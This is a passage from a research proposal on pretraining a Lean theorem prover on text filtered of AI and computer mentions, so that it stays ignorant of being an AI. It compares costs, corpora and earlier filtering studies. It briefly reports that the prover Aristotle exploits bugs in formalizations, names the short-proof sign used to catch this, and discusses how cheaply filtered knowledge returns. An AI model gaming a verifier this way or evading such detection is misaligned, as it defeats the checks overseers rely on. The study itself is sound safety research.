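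Goedel-Prover-V2's 88.1% with 32 attempts is a realistic target within the specialist standard. ByteDance's Seed-Prover is a much harder target. Leang and colleagues class Seed-Prover with AlphaProof as a frontier system, and list Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as the open-source competition.

High scores can also reflect familiarity with the test. Leang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the MiniF2F problems into related ones, for instance by generalising them, and every prover they tested lost accuracy. Some of the new problems may be harder, but the provers may also have seen the originals, or something close to them, during training. Twins trained from scratch have an advantage because the experimenters can search the whole corpus for test problems and remove them. They could then use the rewritten set as a further check.

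The general models behind the mathematical results of 2026 set the research standard, which differs in kind from the others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that on 1 August OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. In September OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. According to Jiang and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked on it at once and produced some 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

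A high score on a list of short statements wouldn't show that a prover can match such work. First Proof, a test built from research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept private, is closer to that standard. In its October round, GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten problems and a system called ProofCouncil passed nine. But entrants write proofs for human referees, so a prover that outputs only Lean tactics would need a second system to explain its proofs.

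For Lean provers, Lean's own leaderboard of hard formalization problems would be a better fit. Its preferred problems already have a public solution in ordinary mathematical language and need few definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The leading entry, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 problems.

PutnamBench can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, proved 669 of its 672 problems with Anthropic's Fable 5, a general model, without extra training. They gave it Lean tools and let it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself, more than 300 on the hardest problems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that had full scores on the leaderboard by the end of September.

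A benchmark that is too easy for frontier provers can still suit the experiment, as long as the twins have room to do better or worse. NanoProof fails about half of MiniF2F, so a change in ability in either direction could show up there, subject to statistical error. PutnamBench would be useless at that scale because both twins would probably score close to zero. It is the better test for provers like Goedel-Prover-V2, which score near the top of MiniF2F but solve about an eighth of PutnamBench.

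### A cheap experiment or an informative one

A full NanoProof run took 65 chip-hours for pretraining and the Mathlib stage, 180 for reinforcement learning and 44 for the final test, or 289 in total. Assuming a round rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one prover would cost about $580, a pair about $1,200 and five pairs about $6,000. Failed runs, the filter and the CPUs needed to run Lean would add to this, but a university group could still afford it.

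The group could save money by comparing the twins before reinforcement learning, when each prover has used only about 65 chip-hours, or $130. A large gap would be an early warning that the filter had removed useful mathematics. A small gap would be less informative, since reinforcement learning could widen or close it.

An experiment aimed at the specialist standard costs far more, mainly because the provers that meet it are built on models with so much pretraining. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the model behind BFS-Prover took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, some 2,000 times NanoProof's total. On A100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, that would take about 1.7 million chip-hours. At the same assumed price, pretraining two such models would cost nearly $7 million. A prover trained from scratch might reach similar scores with less text, chosen for its mathematics, but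 nobody has shown this.

Repeating AlphaProof's training for two provers would cost about $12.5 million at $2 per TPU-hour. This includes $4.8 million for translating one set of problems that both provers would share. It excludes the additional training on each test problem, which would cost about $24,000 per problem for each prover. Using an existing public set of statements would avoid the translation cost but might make the provers weaker.

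Between these extremes, a group could combine a network of AlphaProof's size with less reinforcement learning. One pass through 300 billion tokens would take about 12,000 A100-hours at 40% of maximum speed. Reinforcement learning on the scale of HyperTree Proof Search, whose training used 1,260 A100-days, would add about 30,000 A100-hours.

| Experiment | Rough cost of one pair | Standard it could meet |
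|---|---|---|
| NanoProof and a filtered twin | $1,200 | Small-scale |
| 3 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens, moderate reinforcement learning | $170,000 | Uncertain, probably between small-scale and specialist |
| Pretraining like that behind BFS-Prover | $7 million, plus later training | Specialist |
| AlphaProof and a filtered twin | $12.5 million | Specialist, and possibly some research-level statements |
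| Two frontier general models | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Research |

The last figure is a guess, because developers rarely publish what their largest models cost to train. Using a finished model is much cheaper. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page gives an average cost of about $74 for each PutnamBench problem its system solved, or roughly $50,000 for the whole benchmark. Running GPT-6 Astra on its ten First Proof problems cost only $36. These prices don't include training, and this experiment requires training a second model from scratch.

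A frontier laboratory also has little reason to pay for a second, filtered version of its main product, because customers expect a general model to know what AI is. A specialised prover like AlphaProof is the more plausible candidate for a large experiment. If the filtered version were as strong, the laboratory could use it for proofs and lose nothing that its customers want.

I would start with NanoProof, first testing the released weights for knowledge about AI and then training several pairs. This would show whether the filter works and how much mathematics it removes, though even a clear success would not show that a prover trained this way can meet the specialist or research standards. A mistake at this stage would cost hundreds of dollars to correct.

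I would most like to see the $170,000 version funded next. Its unfiltered twin would be much more likely to learn something about AI from its training text, which gives the filter something to remove. Tice and colleagues have already pretrained general models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text, so a well-funded research group could do this part. The main uncertainty is whether reinforcement learning on that budget would produce a prover strong enough for specialists to take seriously. The group could find out by training the unfiltered twin first, and pay for the filtered one only if the result was good enough.

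## Where mathematical text mentions computers, AI and its own author

How much text the experimenters must remove depends on what they count as a mention. A narrow filter would remove mentions of AI systems, machine learning and AI companies, along with text from which a model could learn about itself. With a strict filter, the experimenters would also remove mentions of computers in general, hoping that a prover with no concept of a computer could not work out that it is a program running on one.

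### Web pages, forums and textbooks

In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the web collection that NanoProof's pretraining text comes from. They took the addresses of mathematical pages from four earlier datasets and fetched the originals from 98 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dated 2014 to 2024. A text-only browser converted about 230 million pages to plain text. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then deleted menus and other clutter, corrected typing errors and put the formulas into a standard notation. A classifier that favours school-level reasoning then scored each page, and NanoProof's text came from the 45 million documents with the top two scores.

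The dates help the experiment, because nearly nine of those eleven years came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and people could paste its answers into a forum. The use of Phi-4 is a drawback, because every page has passed through a language model. If Phi-4 sometimes added a remark of its own, such as a note that it had cleaned up the text, the remark would now be in the training data. It certainly changed some wording. When another model compared 100 cleaned pages with the originals, it rated the collection slightly less faithful than two older datasets. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute this to the clean-up compressing or rewriting context.

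They also found code snippets in about 1.44 million documents in the subset, or 3.2%, all of which a strict filter would have to deal with. The code count is weak evidence of how often the documents mention AI. In general web text, the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.30% of their main pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage. I would guess that the rate is much lower in school mathematics, where people rarely discuss robots or technology companies. The collection is public, so the rate would be easy to measure. If it were 2%, a random sample of 10,000 pages would normally give an estimate within 0.3 percentage points.

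Forums and homework sites dominate the wider collection. Math Help Forum supplies 8.4% of the documents, the homework site Jiskha 5.3% and Mathematics Stack Exchange 2.4%. Students there ask why a calculator gives a different answer from theirs or how to plot a curve, and since late 2022 some have asked whether ChatGPT's answer is right. The narrow filter needs to catch only the questions about ChatGPT. The strict filter would also have to remove most of the 1.5 million pages from Wolfram's forums, where people discuss its mathematical software.

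Quality scores do not screen out this kind of text. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reproduce a page from a rival dataset that repeatedly describes the "Integral Calculator" as a free online tool. The dataset's own classifier had given the page a mathematics score of 0.9997 out of 1.

Textbooks enter a training corpus either as web pages or through collections that include them deliberately. A textbook's date is probably the best guide to its mentions of computers and AI. An old calculus book may have a few exercises for a programmable calculator, while a recent book on linear algebra or probability is likely to use machine learning as an application. A group that adds textbooks should sample each decade separately, since a single average would hide this difference.

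### Research papers

The best figures on AI mentions come from research mathematics. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a language model to search all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for statements that their authors had used AI. It found them in 3,575 papers (10.9%), and the monthly share rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. Help with language and formatting was the most common use, but 1,225 papers reported help with constructing proofs.

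The share of papers that mention AI must be higher, since a paper can discuss AI without its authors having used it. To begin checking the results by hand, Jin and colleagues searched the papers for the names of AI models and got about 5,000 matches, roughly 15% of the total.

Authors disclosed AI use in 20% of combinatorics papers but only 5.5% of papers on partial differential equations. A filter that deleted every paper with a disclosure would therefore remove a much larger share of the combinatorics papers. A prover trained on the rest might be worse at combinatorics because it had seen less of it, not because it lacked self-knowledge. Deleting only the disclosure from each paper would avoid this problem.

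Disclosures of AI use will probably get longer. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks authors to include a section on the tools they used, including language models. *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025), a paper whose main inequality came out of work with AI, recommends that such a section include or link to sample prompts. A prompt is a bigger problem for the filter than an acknowledgement, because it shows how people instruct a model and what they expect back.

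NanoProof's web text stops in 2024, so it contains almost none of this. A larger corpus that included research papers could stop at the end of 2021, which would leave out about five years of mathematics. I doubt competition problems need much from those years.

### Mathlib and other Lean code

Mathlib has about 2 million lines, according to Rothgang's *Growing mathlib*. Many of its comments concern software. A bot posts weekly counts of some of these comments in the Lean community's chat, and the posts are archived in Zulip Chat Archive's *Technical Debt Counters* (2024). On 16 December 2025, Mathlib had 505 porting notes left over from its translation from an older version of Lean, or about one for every 4,000 lines. It also had 48 notes on changes required by newer versions of Lean and 146 exceptions to one of the automatic style checks. In June 2024 it had 7,371 porting notes, so an older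 copy of Mathlib is much harder to clean than a recent one.

The bot does not count mentions of AI, though anyone could search the library for them in a few minutes. Contributors mostly credit AI outside the source files. One says in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that Mathlib has named Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, as a co-author in commit messages, the short notes that accompany each change. Another thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) is about a draft policy on disclosing AI use in proposed changes. A corpus built only from source files contains neither the commit messages nor these discussions.

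Lean code outside Mathlib is riskier. Some public files open with a comment saying that Aristotle, an AI system, edited them and listing the theorems it proved. A prover trained on such comments would learn that AI systems write Lean proofs, which is perhaps the most important fact to keep from it.

The chat archive is a public website, so a web crawl can pick it up. In one post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a Mathlib maintainer warns that Aristotle is "happy to exploit bugs in your formalizations", and that a very short proof of a hard problem may mean it has found a contradiction in the user's assumptions. This short passage worries me more than a thousand acknowledgements to ChatGPT would, because it describes both a way for a prover to cheat and the sign people use to catch it.

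### From easy removals to impossible ones

Plain discussion of AI is the easiest to remove, because the filter can delete the whole document and lose little. For example, *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (Buzzard, 2024), a mathematics journal article, explains that language models predict the next token, suggests training them to write formal proofs, and points out that a system trained on the internet has already seen the answers to past olympiad problems. It also describes some real mathematics, but a prover could learn that elsewhere.

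Acknowledgements and pasted chatbot output are harder to filter out because they are often a sentence or two inside a useful page. They tend to use stock phrases that a filter can match, but much pasted output contains none, and the filter will miss it. I don't think this matters much for keeping the prover ignorant of AI, because a correct proof by ChatGPT that never mentions ChatGPT contains no facts about AI. Many such proofs might still teach the prover a chatbot's style.

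Machine-learning theory is hard to filter because the mathematics is itself about the targeted subject. Results on neural networks are often results about sums and compositions of simple functions, and someone could restate them that way, but this takes skill, and a filter that can only delete would lose the theorem. Filtering is easier when AI appears only in a theorem's history. Buzzard describes a theorem about knots that mathematicians found after using a neural network to identify the relevant quantities. The theorem bounds the difference between two of a knot's measurements in terms of two others. Neither the statement nor the measurements involve a network, so the filter can delete the history and keep the theorem.

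Only the strict filter affects text on computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. The theory's standard tool is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, and its most famous result is that no such machine can decide in every case whether a given machine will eventually halt. Mathematicians can define the theory without mentioning machines by using recursive functions, which are built from simple operations on whole numbers, but most textbooks mention machines and Mathlib contains formal definitions of them.

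Proofs that rely on a computer are harder still for the strict filter. In 1996 William McCune used an automated prover to settle the Robbins conjecture, which concerns axioms for Boolean algebra. Other mathematicians later wrote the proof out in readable form, so a corpus could keep that version and omit the program. The same can't be done for the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. According to Buzzard, every known proof needs a computation too large for people to do, so if the strict filter removes the computation, the theorem is left without a proof.

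A strict filter for a Lean prover must make an exception for Lean, because the prover does all its work in that programming language. But Lean ignores ordinary comments when it checks a proof, and a simple program can strip them all.

### Words with more than one meaning

A filter that matches words would remove a lot of ordinary mathematical text, because many of the words used in AI have other meanings. The kernel of a linear map is the set of vectors it sends to zero, but machine learning has kernel methods, and Lean's kernel is the small program that checks proofs. A transformer is a kind of neural network, but also a device in physics exercises about voltage. Economists prove theorems about agents, graph theorists study flows through networks, and many school pages begin with a list of learning objectives. Even "computer" is ambiguous. Buzzard notes that in the 1600s the word meant a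 person who calculates, and that two such people, Felkel and Vega, published the tables of factorisations from which Legendre guessed how common prime numbers are.

"AI" may be the worst word to filter on. Writers of olympiad geometry problems conventionally label a triangle ABC and the centre of its inscribed circle I, so AI is the line from corner A to that centre and appears in a great many problems. A filter that deleted every page containing "AI" would remove a noticeable part of the subject.

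Product names cause the same problem. In the papers Jin and colleagues studied, mathematicians credit systems including Claude, Aristotle and Gauss. Claude is also the first name of several well-known mathematicians, and Gauss's name appears throughout mathematics. Of the roughly 5,000 papers that matched the search for model names, at least 1,400 had no confirmed disclosure of AI use. Some of these presumably discuss AI without using it, and others may just name a person, so a filter has to consider the sentence around each name.

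### Self-reference that belongs to mathematics

The filter should keep logical statements that refer to themselves, because a model learns nothing about itself from reading about them. One example is the sentence G in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Each formula of arithmetic gets a code number, so a formula about numbers can also describe formulas. Gödel constructed G, with code number g, to be equivalent to "no proof exists of the formula with number g". G therefore refers to itself only through a number, and the axioms cannot prove it if they are consistent.

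Kleene's recursion theorem is a similar result for programs. It guarantees that for any computable rule f that turns each program into another program, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns a program into one that prints the original program's text, then e prints its own text. The theorem therefore shows that programs can use their own code. That would be useful to a system that already knew it was a program, but a system couldn't learn from the theorem that it is one. The narrow filter should keep the theorem, and the strict filter would have to restate it in terms of recursive functions.

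The "we" of mathematical writing is also harmless. "We now show that f is continuous" refers to an author, or to the author and reader together, without describing either. A prover that formed a belief about itself from such sentences would probably conclude, falsely, that it is a human mathematician. "As a language model, I cannot check this integral" is different, because a language model that applied it to itself would be right. As a working test, I would count a sentence as self-referential if it describes its writer or reader in a way that is true of the prover.

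### Ten snippets under the two filters

The snippets below are invented. "Edit" means that the filter changes or deletes part of the text and keeps the rest.

| Snippet | Narrow filter (AI only) | Strict filter (all computers) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let AI meet BC at D, where I is the incentre of triangle ABC." | Keep | Keep |
| "Napier's computers took a year to finish the table of logarithms." | Keep | Keep, since they were people |
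| "Language models now solve most olympiad problems." | Remove | Remove |
| "This proves the lemma for all primes p > 5. We thank Claude for suggesting the last step." | Edit: delete the thanks | Edit: delete the thanks |
| "As an AI language model, I cannot draw the line, but its slope is 2." | Remove | Remove |
| "A neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on [0, 1]." | Edit: "Sums of terms a·σ(wx + b), for a suitable fixed σ, can approximate…" | Same edit |
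| "No Turing machine can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts." | Keep | Remove, or restate with recursive functions |
| "Four colours suffice for every map. A computer checked the remaining cases." | Keep | Edit: delete the second sentence |
| `example : 2 + 2 = 4 := by norm_num -- simp was too slow` | Keep | Edit: delete the comment after the two dashes |
| "In this theory, G is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof." | Keep | Keep |

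The narrow filter loses no theorem here if it can edit snippets. If it could only keep or remove them whole, it would also lose the lemma about primes and the approximation theorem.

The strict filter removes the halting theorem unless somebody rewrites it, and it removes the reason to believe the four-colour theorem. Over a whole corpus it would also remove most of complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, and much of cryptography and the theory of algorithms. It would remove a large part of numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate answers, which was the primary field of 2,195 of the papers that Jin and colleagues collected, or nearly 7%. Some results that were found with a computer's help would survive. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer arrived at their conjecture about cubic equations from data that a Cambridge machine had computed overnight, but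 the conjecture itself concerns only numbers.

I think the main experiment should use the narrow filter. The strict filter removes far more mathematics, including code that may help with proving, and it can't achieve its purpose in a Lean prover. It might still be worth training a third prover on strictly filtered text to see how much ability is lost.

### What a prover could infer from Lean

A reader could learn a good deal about computers from Lean code that never mentions them. The rigid syntax suggests that a machine reads it. Many proofs consist of a single command, such as `simp` or `norm_num`, that shows a human reader no argument or calculation, so something else must be filling in the steps.

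Full Mathlib files give stronger hints, which together make it hard to avoid concluding that a machine checks the proofs. The option `maxHeartbeats` limits how much work Lean may spend on a piece of code. Dated labels on outdated theorems show roughly how recent the library is. Mathlib's documentation describes a check that warns if a file lacks the standard opening, with its copyright notice and list of authors.

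The evidence that a machine also writes the proofs is weaker. Commands such as `norm_num` show that machines complete small steps, and a prover might extrapolate from that. To conclude that it is such a machine itself, it would have to connect what it has read with what it is doing. Lean code would not reveal how companies train and test neural networks, which is the knowledge a deceptive system would most need.

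NanoProof would have less information than this reader. Its Mathlib examples keep the tactics but leave out the options, dates and documentation. Kripner and Straka add a marker to each input to indicate whether the network should produce a tactic or an estimate of the remaining proof. The marker is a faint trace of the training procedure, but the network can respond to it correctly without any concept of training.

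These clues would matter more if the filter missed something. A prover that had already worked out that machines check proofs, and perhaps write them, would need very little more text to work out the rest. The maintainer's warning about Aristotle might be enough. So I would strip the comments from any Lean files in the corpus, even under the narrow filter, and exclude the chat archive entirely.

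## Earlier filtering experiments and what they cost

Several groups have removed a subject from a model's training text and measured what the model lost, both in that subject and elsewhere. None trained a theorem prover, and only one removed text about AI. The others removed dangerous biology, weapons information, medicine, viral proteins, or everything written after a certain year.

### Removing discussion of AI

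Tice and colleagues tested whether stories and warnings about badly behaved AI teach models to behave badly. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mostly longer or better documents. One model learned from ordinary text and another from text that had passed a word filter. Training each model took about 20,000 chip-hours, which they price at $35,000.

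The filter used a list of 685 terms. It removed any document that contained one of 221 terms, which included the names of AI companies and safety organisations, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical words such as "transformer". It used the other 464 terms only in combination, removing a document if it contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and a word from a second group, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". For example, it would remove a news story about a robot that kills people but would normally keep one about a robot that sorts parcels.

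To tune the list, they labelled 529 documents, 230 of which described misaligned AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. They wanted the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating randomly chosen documents that had passed. Because they built the list to catch those 230 documents, its success on them does not show how much it would miss elsewhere.

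They accepted many false alarms in return for high recall, and describe such a list as probably unsuitable for production training. It would work especially badly on mathematics. The list ignores capitalization, and its second group of words includes "goals", so it would flag a geometry page that mentions the line AI and opens with learning goals as text about a dangerous machine.

Both models then went through the same chat training and took seven benchmarks:

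| Benchmark | What it tests | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical sense | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE | Handling the letters within words | 0.33 | 0.28 |
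| Average | | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The filter lowered scores by one point on average. The largest drop was on CUTE, but it may be noise, since it is hard to see why text about AI would help a model with spelling.

The unchanged arithmetic score is the most encouraging result here for a prover, but the two matching scores of 0.35 could be partly luck. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition, and GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so sampling error alone could hide a difference of three or four points. They also trained nine other versions of the model, each with some extra AI-written documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI, and the arithmetic scores of those versions ranged from 0.24 to 0.38. The lowest came from a filtered corpus in which such documents made up only about 1% of the text. Either small changes to the corpus can greatly affect arithmetic, or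 the scores vary a lot from run to run.

Both models' chat training also included about 270,000 mathematics examples, which may have hidden a difference between the two. Neither model was good at arithmetic. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 0.86 on the same benchmark. A filter might do little harm to a model that solves a third of school problems and more to one that solves most of them. Nobody tested either model on formal proofs.

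Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training data but deliberately kept basic knowledge of what AI is. The model needed that knowledge for their main test, which told it that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to an unfiltered corpus reduced the figure to 9%, and they recommend this over filtering. That doesn't help someone who wants a prover ignorant of AI, because it puts more text about AI into the corpus.

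So the study answers a narrower question than the prover experiment would. It shows that a developer can remove text about AI, nearly a tenth of a web corpus, and still get a general model of about the same quality.

### Removing a dangerous subject

Tice and colleagues took their unfiltered model, already pretrained, from *Deep Ignorance*, an earlier project in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to make models ignorant of biology that could help somebody build a weapon. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues went further than Tice and colleagues in testing whether the knowledge was really gone.

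O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, then flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of these terms. They flagged 8.42% of the main pretraining documents, and both of their filters removed all of these. The filters differed in the last 50 billion tokens of training. There the strong filter again removed every flagged document, 9.36% of the total. The weak filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which judged them by their meaning and kept nearly half, so the filter removed only 4.96% of the total. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

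They also replaced the deleted text with documents that contained the suspicious terms but that the classifier had cleared, so the filtered models still trained on about as much science as the unfiltered one. Random replacements would have reduced the amount of biology in general, making any loss harder to explain.

The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the removed material. They showed no loss on benchmarks of general knowledge, language and common sense. This is the clearest demonstration so far that filtering can produce real ignorance of a technical subject with little effect on a model's other abilities.

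Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of finding it, from matching names to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply written rules. Claude did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines recall and precision, and a perfect score is 1). Running Claude over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller model that they had trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

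They also tried filtering with the small model and Claude in sequence. This should have worked at least as well as the small model alone, but the trained model ended up slightly better at weapons questions than if they had filtered nothing. They suspect the problem was the test documents. They had no labelled web pages, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples, which may be quite different from real pages. A high F1 score on artificial documents is evidently a poor guide to how well a filter works on a real corpus.

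With the filter that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues do not report how much text they removed. One likely reason for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Anthropic looked for a threshold that did no visible harm.

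Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in scores for prose, code, general knowledge or the natural sciences at that threshold. When the researchers made it stricter, scores in chemistry and biology fell most. Only mathematics showed no clear pattern, with some thresholds lowering the score and others raising it. This variation looks like noise, but it also means the experiment could not have detected a small loss in mathematics.

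All of these were general language models. A model that works only with protein sequences is more like a prover in one respect, because it specializes in a formal language of its own. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team largely from the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. The strictest filter removed every known viral protein from the data and any non-viral proteins that closely resembled one.

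At 650 million parameters, the filter increased the prediction error on viral proteins by about 0.4 nats. On other proteins, it changed the error by at most 0.008 nats at any model size. The models evidently learned little about other proteins from viral ones.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the models could predict the effects of mutations, and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Small filtered and unfiltered models differ little because neither has learned much about viruses. This is another reason to doubt that filtered and unfiltered provers the size of NanoProof would differ much.

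The effect also varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss. For the family that includes influenza, the filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one, although it had not been trained on any protein from that family. The unfiltered model may have learned little about influenza to begin with, or the filtered model may have generalized from other proteins. Filtering could affect a prover just as unevenly. The prover might be unable to answer questions about AI companies but still describe fairly accurately how a proof-writing program works, and an average score over many questions would not show this.

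### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens, each classified in context, instead of deleting whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of tokens automatically, because labelling them by hand would have been very slow. They used an existing language model, Gemma 2, in which other researchers had identified thousands of internal features that respond to particular kinds of text. About 600 of these respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier on the sample and ran it on the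 whole corpus.

These experiments treated in two ways the medical tokens that the filter found. In masking, the model still reads the tokens but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each token, so the model never sees it. Removal hides more but leaves gaps in the sentences.

After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents had a far smaller effect, leaving the model about as good as an ordinary one trained with one thirtieth of the computation. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, models trained with either kind of filter scored about as well as somebody guessing. The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other sciences or the humanities.

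The factor of 7,000 is weaker evidence about a prover than it seems, because it measures how well a model predicts text across a whole field, which takes a great deal of reading to learn. The most sensitive facts about AI can take much less. A prover could learn that AI systems write Lean proofs from one sentence that survived filtering, even if it were thousands of times less efficient at predicting text about AI. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about how developers test and monitor AI, but they have not tried it.

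They also give an example of how much a model can learn from a few stray words. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some basic French from short French quotations in some of its English training documents.

When Rathi and Radford randomly swapped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but in one set of trials that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, the strictest settings made the models worse at everything.

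This method is attractive for mathematical text because it could delete an acknowledgement of Claude and keep the lemma. But the trials did not cover mathematics, where a word missing from the middle of a proof may do more harm than one missing from a health article.

### How easily the knowledge returns

A prover trains on proofs after pretraining, so it matters whether further training can bring back what the filter removed. In the most relevant test, from *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues continued training filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The models learned nothing new about dangerous biology, even after more than 10,000 steps. The same articles quickly undid the suppression in models that had been trained on unfiltered text and then trained further to suppress the dangerous knowledge. Training on Lean proofs would therefore probably not restore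 knowledge about AI that a filter had kept out, provided that the proofs contained none.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on the filtered subject, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards had withstood. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs only about $50. Restoring the lost ability in their own protein models cost $47 to $79 at 3 billion parameters and less at smaller sizes. The retraining also made a smaller model slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

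O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing to restoring the knowledge that filtering removed, because experts in dangerous biology are expensive. The documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to put together. A prover would not have this protection, because anyone can download 300 million tokens about AI for free and, if the prover's weights are public, train it on them.

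These amounts also suggest that the filter could be undone by accident. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the total training data for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so even a small amount of concentrated text about AI in a later stage of training could be enough.

Rathi and Radford needed about four times as much retraining to restore a model's normal performance in medicine after removal as after masking. A model apparently still learns something useful from words it reads but isn't trained to predict.

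Filtering the training data can't stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage, because they could still read and use facts they no longer knew. The same would apply to a prover that reads instructions in English, but not to NanoProof, which receives only Lean goals.

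### Filtering by date

A simpler way to remove a modern subject is to train only on text from before it existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Alan Turing described his machine in 1936, and digital computers came later, so talkie is the closest thing to a test of the strict filter.

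Levine and colleagues also trained a modern model with the same design and amount of computation on a large body of web text. Talkie did worse on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed about half of the gap on knowledge tests. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

The numeracy result suggests that a model can learn to handle numbers without reading anything about computers or AI. But the twin was trained on general web text rather than a corpus chosen for its mathematics, so talkie was not compared with a model that was strong in mathematics. Numeracy is also a much more basic skill than proving theorems.

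Transcription errors also make talkie's losses hard to interpret. Nearly all old text comes from scanned pages, and the software that turns the scans into text makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models learned only 30% as efficiently from scanned text as from the same books typed out by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's losses were therefore due to these mistakes rather than the missing decades.

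More surprisingly, talkie solved a few problems on a standard test in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. Levine and colleagues gave it a few finished programs as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. All of the correct answers were single lines or slight changes to one of the examples. For the best one, the prompt contained a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that moves it back by changing a plus sign to a minus.

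The modern twin, which was trained on plenty of code, did far better. But talkie had only a handful of examples, while a prover would learn Lean from hundreds of thousands of proof steps, so the gap doesn't mean that a prover with no concept of a computer would be bad at Lean. The test does show that a model can begin to write formal code without that concept.

Filtering text by date can let later facts through, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to look for phrases that were too modern, but an earlier version of talkie could still name the president of the United States in 1936 and describe his laws. The current version can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

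They also found leaks from the newest scanning software, which uses AI models to read pages. These models sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. The prover experiment could have a similar problem. Phi-4's task was easier because NanoProof's web pages were already text, but the experimenters should still compare a sample of its output with the originals to check for additions.

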